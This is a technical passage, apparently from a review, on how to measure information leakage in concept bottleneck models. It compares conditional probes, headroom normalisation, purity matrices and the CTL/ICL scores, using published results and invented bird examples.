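Almudévar and colleagues calculated the ratio for an ordinary network and several kinds of CBM on the five datasets whose labels they had split into concepts and nuisances. The figures are percentages. A nuisance is "relevant" if it helps determine the task label and "irrelevant" otherwise.

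| Model | MPI3D, relevant | MPI3D, irrelevant | Shapes3D, relevant | Shapes3D, irrelevant | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 11.3 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 7.4 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 40.9 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Energy-based CBM | 25.2 | 6.2 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
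| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2 | 8.7 | 18.4 | 26.6 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3 | 7.0 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

On MPI3D, concept training removed only about a fifth of the relevant nuisance information found in an ordinary network. Concept embeddings held more of it than the ordinary network did, but they were not consistently leakier. On Shapes3D, they scored 15.8 for relevant nuisances and the plain CBM scored 18.1, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

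The CBM's score of 20.6 on the irrelevant nuisance in Shapes3D is probably the most informative figure in the table. This nuisance is orientation, which has no bearing on the object's shape, so the encoder did not need to keep it for the task. The relevant nuisances, the floor and wall colours, scored slightly lower at 18.1, and some of that may come from the classifier inferring colours from the shape. A large part of what a bottleneck leaks may therefore be information irrelevant to its task.

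The autoregressive and stochastic CBMs take account of dependencies between concepts and pass only yes/no values to the task head. They still scored about the same as the plain CBM, because Almudévar and colleagues probed the scores before rounding. Rounding did have a large effect on the predictions: on MPI3D, task accuracy was 99.9% for the plain CBM and 24.2% for these two. (A training penalty that Almudévar and colleagues propose lowers most of the ratios.)

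The ratios on CUB and AwA2 are probably low because the named concepts already determine much of the nuisance. The activations can only remove uncertainty that the concepts leave, so the ratio can't exceed H(N | C) / H(N), where N is the nuisance and C the concepts. If the concepts already remove 95% of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute, a layer that reveals the attribute perfectly scores only 5%. The ordinary network's scores fit this explanation. Its training didn't tie it to the named concepts, yet it scored 3.8 on CUB and 1.5 on AwA2, almost the same as the CBM.

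### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's method accounts for how much information could have leaked by measuring each probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some restricted information predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. The result is the share of the gap between them, called the headroom, that the representation recovers. In the worked example, the headroom was 0.60 bits and the activations recovered 42% of it.

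Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies' estimates of one effect. Each estimate comes with a sampling variance, which describes how noisy it is. The true effect also varies from study to study. The network isn't given this between-study variance and has to infer it from the spread of the estimates. The best weight for a study is 1 divided by the sum of its sampling variance and the between-study variance. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Garg used the sampling variances alone for the floor, and the variances and estimates together for the ceiling.

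The networks were trained on data in which the hidden variance was the main source of scatter. Garg then tested them on data dominated by sampling noise. With linear probes, the networks' activations recovered 95% of the headroom both before and after this shift. Adding the activations to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 before the shift and by 0.31 after it, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because noisier studies contain less information about the hidden variance. The smaller gain alone would suggest that the network represented the hidden variance about half as well after the shift.

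But that 95% is too high. The data came from a known formula, so Garg could also calculate the ceiling exactly. Before the shift it was 0.82, compared with the linear estimate of 0.63. Measured against the exact ceilings, the best probes recovered 78% of the headroom before the shift and 82% after it. The conclusion about the shift holds with either the estimated or the exact ceilings, but estimating a ceiling with a weak classifier makes a representation look more complete than it is.

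These networks had no concept layer, but the same reasoning applies. Headroom can shrink because the named concepts already predict more, as they probably do on CUB, or because the images reveal less. If a tester moves from clear photographs to foggy ones, the background becomes harder to see, and the conditional gain may halve even though the encoder passes on the same share of what is visible.

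Garg's restricted information is part of the input, so with ideal classifiers the ceiling can't be lower than the floor. In a CBM, however, the true concept values are not part of the photograph. On CUB they describe the species even when a branch hides the bird's feet, so they may predict some targets better than the photograph does. The classifier that sets the ceiling should therefore receive both the true concepts and the photograph.

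Dividing by the headroom also becomes unreliable when the headroom is small. Garg reanalysed published probes that predict a user's education level from a language model's activations. A simple classifier using the conversation's wording reached 97% accuracy, leaving 3 percentage points of headroom. A probe with 96% accuracy then scores −24%, and one with 93% scores −117%. Garg compares the raw accuracies in such cases.

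For the same reason, it would be unwise to report only shares of a tiny headroom in place of the small CUB ratios. It is better to publish the losses from predicting with the concepts alone, with the concepts and activations, and with the concepts and input. Readers worried about privacy can then see how many bits a layer reveals, and readers comparing datasets can see what share of the available information the layer retains.

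### The gap between predicted and true concepts

Several leakage measures compare predicted concepts with true ones without giving the classifier both. The concept-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues takes the mutual information between a predicted concept and the task label, subtracts the mutual information between the true concept and the label, and divides by the label's entropy. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same formula and sets negative results to zero.

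Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compare how well predicted concept scores and true concept values predict the task label. They rank the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true values of the weakest concept and one from its predicted score, and repeat this with the two weakest concepts, then three, and so on up to the full set. At each step they record how far the classifier on predicted scores outperforms the other in F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. They count negative gaps as zero, average the results and rescale them so that the maximum is 1. An ordinary CBM scored 0.18 on Shapes3D, 0.41 on CelebA and 0.10 on CUB.

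Starting with the weakest concepts makes the measure sensitive, because the true values of a few nearly irrelevant concepts should predict almost nothing, so any success with their predicted scores stands out. But the measure doesn't distinguish information outside the concept set from information about other named concepts. The Shapes3D task was to detect whether the picture contains a red pill, which the full set of 42 concepts determines. The CBM's 0.18 must therefore come almost entirely from the smaller subsets, whose scores may have carried information about named concepts not yet included. A conditional probe with all 42 true concepts in its baseline would not count that information.

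A gap can also miss leakage. For any activations Z, concepts C and label Y, the two approaches are related by

I(Z; Y | C) = [I(Z; Y) − I(C; Y)] + I(C; Y | Z)

The term in square brackets is the gap. The last term is what the true concepts add once the activations are known. It is never negative, so the conditional measure is at least as large as the gap. In the worked example, the gap was −0.02 bits and the true concepts added 0.27 bits to the activations, giving a conditional gain of 0.25 bits.

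Suppose, as an extreme case, that four equally common species differ in whether they have webbed feet and whether they have a crest. The true "webbed feet" value carries 1 bit about the species. If the unit with that name has learned to track crests instead, it also carries 1 bit, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. But the unit adds a full bit once the true value is known. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal this error, though a unit that tracks mostly webbed feet and partly crests is harder to notice.

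When the activations predict the concepts almost perfectly, the last term is close to zero and the two approaches nearly agree. A gap is then a reasonable shortcut, and Parisini and colleagues found that their score strongly predicted how models behave under intervention. The gap is least trustworthy for models with inaccurate concepts. Debole and colleagues used CLIP to help train a model on CUB that had a leakage score of only 0.01. It identified species almost as well as the ordinary CBM, but its activations matched the named concepts far less closely. It was probably using a good deal of other information, and the gap stayed small because the true concepts predict the species even better than the model did.

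### Finding where the information enters

A single leakage estimate for a whole dataset doesn't show which examples the leakage comes from. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) define leakage as the conditional mutual information I(Y; soft concepts | hard concepts) and estimate it separately for different groups of examples.

They first fit a decision tree that predicts the task label from yes/no concept values. The tree sorts examples through a series of tests, such as whether a digit is wide, and makes a prediction at each final group, or leaf. They then try to split each leaf further using the soft scores of the concepts that led to it. They keep the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so a new split should come from information in the soft scores and not from a looser stopping rule. They estimate leakage as the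 drop in the label's entropy at the split.

On images of the digits 6, 8 and 9, with concepts for length, thickness and width, the tree had fifteen leaves. Soft scores from a sequentially trained encoder extended three of them. The largest gain was 0.230 bits, in a leaf where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly trained encoder, the gain in that leaf was 0.968 bits and accuracy reached 80.7%. Most of the other leaves gained nothing from the sequential scores, so an average over all the images would have hidden that the leakage was concentrated in a few leaves.

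A very small gain may not be leakage. The tree picks the threshold that lowers entropy most, and entropy can't go up on the examples used to pick it, so even a meaningless score would show a slight gain there. One of the sequential splits had a gain of 0.006 bits, which a tester should confirm on held-out examples before calling it leakage.

"Hard concepts" can mean either the annotators' labels or the model's own rounded predictions. Ragkousis and Parbhoo fit their tree to the annotators' labels and use the model's predictions only to sort new examples. The choice matters when the model's mistakes carry information. For example, a model might wrongly predict webbed feet mainly when the background is water. This information counts as leakage when conditioning on the annotators' labels, but not when conditioning on the rounded predictions.

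A tester can measure both parts by training one more classifier on the true concepts and the rounded predictions. The drop in loss from the classifier that receives only the true concepts to this one is the leakage that would remain in a hard bottleneck. The further drop from adding the soft scores is the leakage that rounding would remove. The two drops add up to the full conditional gain.

### When the baseline classifier is too weak

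All these methods depend on a classifier that predicts the target label from the true concepts. If the classifier misses some of what the concepts reveal about the label, the methods wrongly count that as extra information in the activations. An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that the four kinds of bird below are equally common and that the target label is whether a bird dives for food.

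| Webbed feet | Long bill | Score for "webbed feet" | Dives for food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.95 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | No |

A bird dives if it has exactly one of the two features. The true concepts determine the label, so no activation can add information about it. A linear classifier can't represent this rule, because no weighted sum of the two concepts is high when exactly one is present and low otherwise. The best it can do is give every bird a one-half probability of diving, for a loss of 1 bit.

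Once the classifier also receives the score, it can calculate

20 × score − 17 × webbed feet − 1.5

where "webbed feet" is 1 or 0. The result is 0.5 for every bird that dives and −0.5 for every bird that doesn't, so with large enough weights the loss falls almost to zero. The tester would report a gain of 1 bit and an uncertainty reduction ratio of 100%, for a layer that holds nothing beyond the two named concepts. The score does depend on bill length, which may be a fault in that unit, but bill length is itself a named concept.

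The theory does not rule this out. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the gain is zero if the representation is independent of the label and the baseline taken together. Bottleneck activations never meet that condition, because they are meant to predict the concepts in the baseline.

The most direct remedy is a more flexible baseline. With only a few concepts and enough data, the tester may not need to train a classifier, because the frequency of the target label within each combination of concept values can serve as the baseline. With more concepts, it makes sense to try several kinds of classifier and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.

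Garg's study of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, shows how much the choice of baseline classifier can matter. Given only the move number and a square's position, a linear classifier predicted the square's state with 56% accuracy, while an ensemble of decision trees reached 62%. Leaving information out of the baseline distorts the comparison even more. When Garg added a record of which player had placed each disc, baseline accuracy rose to 80%. A linear probe on the network's activations reached 74%, which closed 33% of the gap between the 62% baseline and perfect accuracy but fell short of the 80% baseline.

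*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) compared three classifiers on synthetic data with a controlled amount of extra information in the concept scores, using the task label as the target. The leakage estimates nearly always fell as the true leakage fell, but how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, was the most reliable of the three. A simple neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise.

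Some of their estimates were negative, mostly in the smallest experiments. True leakage can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that sampling noise or poor training outweighed the gain. Overconfidence also biases the estimates, upward if it is in the baseline classifier and downward if it is in the classifier that uses both the concepts and activations. Makonnen and colleagues corrected both biases with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a constant chosen to match its confidence to its accuracy.

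A tester can also check the baseline by shuffling the activations among examples that have identical true concepts, then training and testing the larger classifier again. The shuffle breaks any link between the activations and the target label beyond what the concepts explain, so a gain that remains after the shuffle comes from the weakness of the baseline classifier. In the diving example, birds with the same concepts all have the same score, so the shuffle changes nothing and the gain of 1 bit remains.

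## Choosing where to attach the probe: one unit or the whole layer

Between the input and the task head, a CBM may compute logits, probabilities, rounded values and whole vectors for the same concepts. All of these count as bottleneck activations, and a probe can succeed on one and fail on another. The tester must also choose whether to give the probe the output of one unit or of the whole layer.

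### Logits, probabilities and rounded values

The "webbed feet" unit from the invented bird collection shows how the attachment point changes the result:

| Photograph | Logit | Probability | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, water behind | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Webbed feet, land behind | 1.73 | 0.85 | 1 |
| No webbed feet, water behind | −1.73 | 0.15 | 0 |
| No webbed feet, land behind | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0 |

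The logits and the probabilities each leak 0.72 bits about the background. The rounded values leak nothing because they match the true concept in every photograph. The model computes each column from the one to its left, so moving right can lose information but never add any.

A logit and its probability hold the same information in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, every logit above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1, so the differences between such logits disappear. If a model's units produce logits this large, a probe on the logits may find leakage that a task head using the probabilities never receives.

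Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CBMs with logit bottlenecks were generally less pure than CBMs with sigmoid bottlenecks. This is probably because joint training used the wider range that a logit bottleneck allows. They trained the two kinds of model separately, so the result doesn't show that a logit holds more information than its own sigmoid.

### When the task head receives something else

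In his general description of these models, Espinosa Zarlenga separates a concept's representation, which goes to the task head, from the score that users see. The two are the same number in a sigmoid CBM, but they differ in other designs, where a probe on the displayed scores may reveal little about what drives the predictions.

Some models round their concept predictions after the layer that testers usually probe. The hard CBMs that Almudévar and colleagues describe predict the task only from these rounded values. If a probe finds leakage in the representation before rounding, this matters to anyone concerned about who can see the unrounded values, but the leakage can influence the task predictions only through the rounded values. To learn what the task predictions could depend on, the tester has to probe the rounded values.

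In embedding models, a probe on the displayed probabilities can miss leakage in the concept vectors. Parisini and colleagues trained these models with increasingly strong concept supervision, and with more frequent replacement of concepts by their true values during training. Leakage in the probabilities fell, as it does in ordinary CBMs, but the concept vectors came to hold more information about other concepts. Because the task head receives the vectors, probing only the probabilities would have given the false impression that the models were leaking less.

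*Measuring What Matters* probes the vectors themselves in a model that classifies cartoon robots. The concept list named six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had other types. All six foot concepts were false for these robots, so the concepts could not distinguish pointed feet from flat ones. A logistic regression on the six foot vectors distinguished the two with at least 99% accuracy, although the task head made little use of this information.

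The task head of an embedding model normally receives a mixture of each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, but after an intervention it receives only one of the two. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the concept's true value carried more information about the task than the other vector did. They call this alignment leakage. A probe attached only to the mixtures would not measure the information that the task head receives after an intervention.

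Mahinpei and colleagues found a large difference between probing a full activation map in a concept whitening model and probing a one-number summary of it. Such a model decorrelates the outputs of one layer and rotates them so that chosen outputs line up with concepts. Each output is a map of activations across the image, and the usual purity check reduces each map to one number. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, and two of the eight maps were aligned with "is 1" and "is 2". In the run they report, the summary numbers of these two maps predicted their own concepts with an AUROC above 0.9. But a small network given any one of the eight full maps could predict "is 1", "is 2" or "is 3" with over 95% accuracy.

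That result needs two qualifications. First, each concept is false for about five images in six, so answering "no" every time would give about 83% accuracy. Second, later layers in this model pooled each map into one number before the final linear layer, so that layer received much less information than the probe did. As with rounding, the map contains information that may never reach the final layer.

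### Side channels and models that bypass their concepts

Some CBMs add unnamed units beside the concepts, or a direct connection from the input to the task head, to make up for an incomplete concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such a side channel as a representation shared by all the concepts, which may carry information about both the task and the concepts. A probe on the named units would miss everything in it. It makes sense to report separate results for the named units, the side channel and the two together, because a clean set of named units may still be useful. The tester should also probe the model as people will use it, since its side channel may be gone by then. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a text model whose designers removed its side channel after training.

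The energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters* had almost no leakage in its concept predictions, but it did not use those predictions to predict the label. The model encodes the image once, then predicts the concepts and the label separately from that encoding. It predicts the label from the concepts only when someone overwrites a concept.

These two routes gave very different results in one of the paper's experiments. Overwriting concepts with the model's own rounded predictions did not change any yes/no answer, but it triggered the switch. Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 44.5 percentage points when CLIP had labelled the concepts. A tester would have to probe the shared encoding to learn what information could influence this model's ordinary predictions.

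The safest procedure is to trace in the code exactly what the task head receives at prediction time and to probe all of it. Probing at other points can then help answer narrower questions, such as what a user could infer from the displayed scores.

### Probing one unit at a time

A probe on the whole layer can show that information is present, but not which unit holds it. Someone who wants to know whether it is safe to overwrite the "webbed feet" unit needs to probe that unit by itself.

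Mahinpei and colleagues measured leakage unit by unit in a small synthetic experiment. For each example, they drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, from a normal distribution centred on zero. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The model's only input was seven features computed from the numbers, such as sin(x) + x and the sum of the three squares.

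They then jointly trained a CBM with units for x and y only. It predicted the task label with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a separate network given the true values of those two concepts.

The exact limit for the true concepts is 0.875. If x and y have the same sign, the label is certain, and if their signs differ, it depends entirely on z. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which the separate network achieved. (Mahinpei and colleagues overestimate the limit at about 83%, reasoning that two thirds of the information is available.) To exceed 75%, the CBM had to pass information about z through the units named for x and y.

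To check this, they ranked the examples by each unit's raw output. Since the three concepts are independent, a pure unit should have an AUC of about 0.5 for every concept except its own.

| Model | Named unit, own concept | Named unit, the other named concepts | Named unit, concept z without a named unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for x, y and z | 1.00 | 0.63–0.67 | – |
| Units for x and y | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
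| Units for x and y, plus a free unit | 1.00 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

Even the model with a complete concept set mixed its concepts. Removing z from the set made the units less accurate on their own concepts, and each unit predicted z with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed unit to absorb z only partly helped.

The free unit itself had an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 for z. Mahinpei and colleagues took this to mean that it did not consistently align with the missing concept. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the unit then ranks the examples backwards. The large spread could mean that the unit encoded z well in many runs, with the sign reversed in some. A trained probe would learn the direction in each run. It could also detect patterns that AUC does not measure, such as scores that are extreme for one class and moderate for the other.

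For a single unit, the baseline in the conditional method described earlier can contain either the true value of that unit's own concept or the true values of all the concepts. If the "webbed feet" unit also tracks crests, another concept on the list, its score adds information beyond webbed feet but none beyond the full list. The smaller baseline tests whether the unit encodes only the concept it is named for, and the full baseline tests whether it encodes anything from outside the list.

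### Information spread over several units

Unit-level probes can miss information completely. Suppose that a bird collection contains equal numbers of four kinds of photograph, and that every bird has both webbed feet and a crest:

| Score for "webbed feet" | Score for "crest" | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Land |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | Water |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Water |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Land |

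The background is water half the time whatever the "webbed feet" score is, and the same is true of the "crest" score. Each unit alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the background, and no probe on it, however flexible, can do better than guessing. The background is the exclusive-or of the two scores, water when they differ and land when they match, so the pair determines it exactly and carries 1 bit.

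We also can't attribute the information to either unit alone, because whichever score the probe gets first, the other adds the full bit.

An exact exclusive-or is probably rare in trained models, but milder cases are easy to imagine. In Havasi and colleagues' example, a model encodes cats by scoring fur slightly above tail, and dogs by scoring tail slightly above fur. If both scores also rise and fall with how much of the animal is visible, a probe can't predict the species well from either score alone, but it can always do so from the difference between them.

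The toy experiment probably contains information of this kind. The two units together can predict the task almost perfectly only if they reveal z whenever x and y have different signs, which is half the time. Even if they revealed nothing about z the other half of the time, a joint probe should predict z with an AUC of roughly 0.87, compared with 0.75 for either unit alone.

Adding up unit-level results can also exaggerate leakage. If a hundred units each encode the same bit of information about the background, their separate results add up to 100 bits, but the layer holds only one.

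Joint probes need more data, however. An embedding model with 112 concepts and 16 numbers per concept gives the probe 1,792 inputs, while CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs. The probe may fit chance patterns in the training photographs and do worse on new ones than a probe on one unit. Since the layer includes that unit, a lower joint result is a sign of poor training, not of less information in the layer.

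### The purity matrix and the impurity scores

To summarise unit-level probes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues arrange them in a purity matrix. For k concepts, the entry in row i and column j is

π(Z, C)ᵢⱼ = AUC of a probe that predicts concept j from unit i

Each probe is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The test data supply the examples, with 80% for training the probes and 20% for evaluating them. A second matrix, π(C, C), uses true concept values in place of the unit outputs, so it shows how well the concepts predict each other anyway. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures the distance between the two matrices:

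OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(Z, C) − π(C, C)‖

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score equals twice the root mean square difference between the matrices' entries. Corresponding entries should differ by no more than 0.5, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so the score rises whether a unit predicts a concept better or worse than it should. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they define impurity as either excess or missing information in a unit. But it makes the score a poor measure of leakage alone. Suppose a model has five unrelated concepts, and each unit predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.8 and carries no information about the others. The five diagonal entries are each 0.2 too low, which gives an OIS of 0.18 with no leakage. That is not much below the 0.23 for the deliberately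 contaminated scores described earlier.

Errors in the probes also add up in the OIS, even when they average zero. If the five units are perfect but chance shifts each of the 20 off-diagonal entries by 0.03, half up and half down, the OIS is 0.05. Averaging the OIS over many runs would not remove this bias, so a tester should average the matrices first and then calculate the score. Reporting the diagonal separately, and keeping the signs of the other differences, would distinguish excess information from poor concept learning.

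The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for information about a concept that is spread over several units. For a threshold β between 0 and 1, the niche of concept j contains every unit whose absolute correlation with the concept is above β. The niche impurity NIⱼ(β) is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the concept from the units outside its niche. The score averages this over all concepts and thresholds:

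NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σⱼ NIⱼ(β) dβ

A value of 0.5 is supposed to mean that units outside the niche carry no information about the concept, and 1 that they predict it perfectly. Unlike the OIS, this score doesn't subtract how well the true concepts predict each other, so ordinary correlations between concepts raise it, as do inaccurate units. For example, if a hard model has independent concepts that are each true half the time, and every unit is right in 85% of cases, each unit has a correlation of 0.7 with its concept. At thresholds above 0.7, the concept's own unit falls outside the niche, so the classifier can use it. The NIS is then about 0.6, even though the model has no leakage.

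The NIS can also miss information. It uses one classifier, trained on the whole layer, for all the niches and masks the units excluded from each. If the classifier learned to rely on each concept's own unit, it may make little use of the others when that unit is masked.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) identifies another limit to both scores by testing whether changes to irrelevant parts of an image can alter a concept prediction. On simple synthetic images, the effect of these changes varied greatly between three-layer and seven-layer encoders, but the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47. The impurity scores measure what units reveal about other concepts on ordinary images, so a unit with a good score can still depend on the wrong pixels.

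Both scores remain in use. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) relies on them to measure leakage.

### Leakage scores without probes

Parisini and colleagues replace the probes with direct estimates of mutual information. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the gap measure described earlier, with negative values set to zero:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Zᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

Zᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, Cᵢ its true value and Y the task label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts share with how much the true ones share:

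ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ) / √(H(Zᵢ)H(Zⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

The scores for a whole model are averages over concepts and over pairs of concepts, so a large leak in one unit can have little effect on them. If one unit out of 112 has a CTL of 0.5 and the rest have none, the model's CTL is 0.004.

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from distances between examples. For each example, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour on both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable separately. Many examples will be close on one variable and far apart on the other if the variables are unrelated, but few will if they are strongly related. The method trains no network, so it avoids one source of variation between runs.

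Parisini and colleagues make three arguments against the impurity scores. The first is that the OIS varies widely when they recalculate it for the same model. In one comparison, they took two Shapes3D models that predicted every concept and label correctly, and overwrote all the concepts with their true values. One model kept its accuracy, while the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a task head trained on true concepts. CTL and ICL clearly separated the two models, but the OIS was too variable to do so. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had reported that the OIS hardly changes with probe size once the probe has at least 32 hidden units. Both findings can hold, because a score that is stable across probe sizes can still vary between runs.

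Their second argument concerns hard models, which they treat as free of leakage. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, while the OIS was clearly above zero and the NIS was high. Based on the arithmetic above, this is probably because imperfect units raise both impurity scores. In CTL, an imperfect unit usually gives a negative difference, which the formula sets to zero.

The third argument is that CTL and ICL better predict what happens under intervention. For each dataset, Parisini and colleagues trained dozens of soft and logit CBMs with different concept weights. They replaced all the concept scores with true values, then correlated each leakage score with how far accuracy fell below that of a task head trained on true concepts.

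| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-concept toy data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three-concept toy data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
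| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL outperformed the OIS on all eight datasets, but the OIS had a slightly higher correlation than ICL on three of them. This contradicts Parisini and colleagues' conclusion that both of their scores outperform the OIS on every dataset. ICL is the fairer comparison with the OIS because neither considers the task label. CTL does, which gives it an advantage in predicting the accuracy lost under intervention, because that loss is measured on the task. The results are good evidence for using CTL to anticipate failed interventions, but weaker evidence that ICL should replace the OIS as a measure of mixing between concepts.

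Anything that affects two predicted concept scores at once can also raise ICL, because it compares those scores with each other. If blur pushes every predicted score towards the middle, the scores will share information about image quality, and ICL will count that as leakage between concepts. The OIS avoids this by testing whether a unit predicts another concept's true value. All three metrics would be zero for an exclusive-or spread over two units, since they consider only single units and pairs of concepts.

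*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* applied CTL and ICL to a jointly trained model that classifies news articles from text and images. Concepts that the model detected poorly had higher CTL, and concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. The OIS formula partly builds in a link between poor detection and impurity. CTL doesn't count missing information as leakage, so the link found here is more likely to be real.

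Parisini and colleagues do not subtract the true concepts' contribution for concept vectors. The bias of a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so an estimate for a 16-number vector is not comparable with one for a yes/no value. Instead, they report how much each vector reveals about the task, the other concepts and its own concept. These figures can be used to compare similar models, but they don't show how much of the information about the task or the other concepts is leakage. Conditional probing allows the subtraction because both of its terms are prediction losses on the same held-out examples. It is therefore the better choice for an embedding model, provided the tester has enough data to train a probe on the vectors.

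## Linear or nonlinear: how much capacity to give the probe

A probe may fail because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to extract it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made contaminated scores by hand that show how large the difference can be. Each concept's score also encodes the other four concepts. The score is between 0 and 0.05 if the concept is absent and between 0.95 and 1 if it is present. Each range is divided into 16 slices about 0.003 wide, and the slice containing the score gives the other four concepts as a binary number.

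Suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. Going up through a band, the first hidden concept is absent for eight slices and then present for eight. The second alternates every four slices, the third every two and the fourth every slice. The simplest probe gives one answer below a single cut-off and the other answer above it. For the first hidden concept, the best cut-off is in the middle of the lower band and gives the right answer in 24 of the 32 slices.

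| Hidden concept | Best single cut-off | Best single cut-off if the score's own concept is known | Cut-offs needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 100% | 3 |
| Second | 62.5% | 75% | 7 |
| Third | 56.3% | 62.5% | 15 |
| Fourth | 53.1% | 56.3% | 31 |

A decision tree with five levels can make all 31 cuts, so it can predict every hidden concept with 100% accuracy. The score contains one full bit of information about each concept, but a tester who tried only single cuts would conclude that the fourth concept had hardly leaked.

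The middle column shows an advantage of conditional probing. A linear probe that also receives the true value of the score's own concept can subtract 0.95 whenever that concept is present, which shifts the upper band onto the lower one. The linear probe then does better on all four hidden concepts.

These are the best results a cut-off could achieve, and training may not reach them. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, minimises cross-entropy, and a sharp cut-off in the lower band would assign high probability to the wrong label for a quarter of the examples. Without the true concept, the trained probe therefore predicts nearly the same probability for every example. For the first hidden concept, its accuracy is 50% and it gains less than 0.001 bits. Its AUC is still 0.75 because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

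### How published measures scored the code

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the clean and contaminated scores using their own two impurity scores and four measures from research on disentanglement, the attempt to represent each property of the data in its own unit. The figures are percentages. Higher is worse for the two impurity scores and better for the other four measures.

| Measure | Clean | Contaminated |
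|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity score (OIS) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Niche impurity score (NIS) | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| SAP | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Mutual information gap | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| R⁴ | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 |

Only the impurity scores clearly separated the two versions. The DCI difference was statistically significant but under half a percentage point.

The mutual information gap compares the two units that carry the most information about a concept. In the contaminated version every unit determines every concept, so the true gap is zero, but the measured gap was near 100%. This is probably because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information with a 20-bin histogram. Over a range from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, the same width as a band. All 16 slices of a band therefore fell into one bin, and the histogram in effect rounded the scores to yes or no.

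The OIS detected the contamination but greatly underestimated it. The concepts in this experiment were mildly correlated, so one true concept predicted another with an AUC of about 0.58. Probes that decoded the slices perfectly would have had an AUC of 1 everywhere, giving an OIS of about 75%. Ranking the examples by their raw scores, with no probe, would have given an OIS above 25%. In theory, the probes' 32 hidden units are just enough to make 31 cuts, but after 25 passes through the training data the probes had probably learned little more than the overall ranking.

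### Simple probes, strong probes and description length

Researchers who probe language models have argued for years about how much capacity a probe should have. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) sorts the positions by what each side wants a probe to measure. Some researchers prefer linear probes because a network's last layer is usually linear, so the network has to arrange information in a form that layer can use. Others want to know how easy the information is to extract, and recommend the simplest probe that still performs well. On the hand-made code, both approaches distinguish the first hidden concept, which needs three cuts, from the fourth, which needs 31, but neither is a good way to find out how much information is present.

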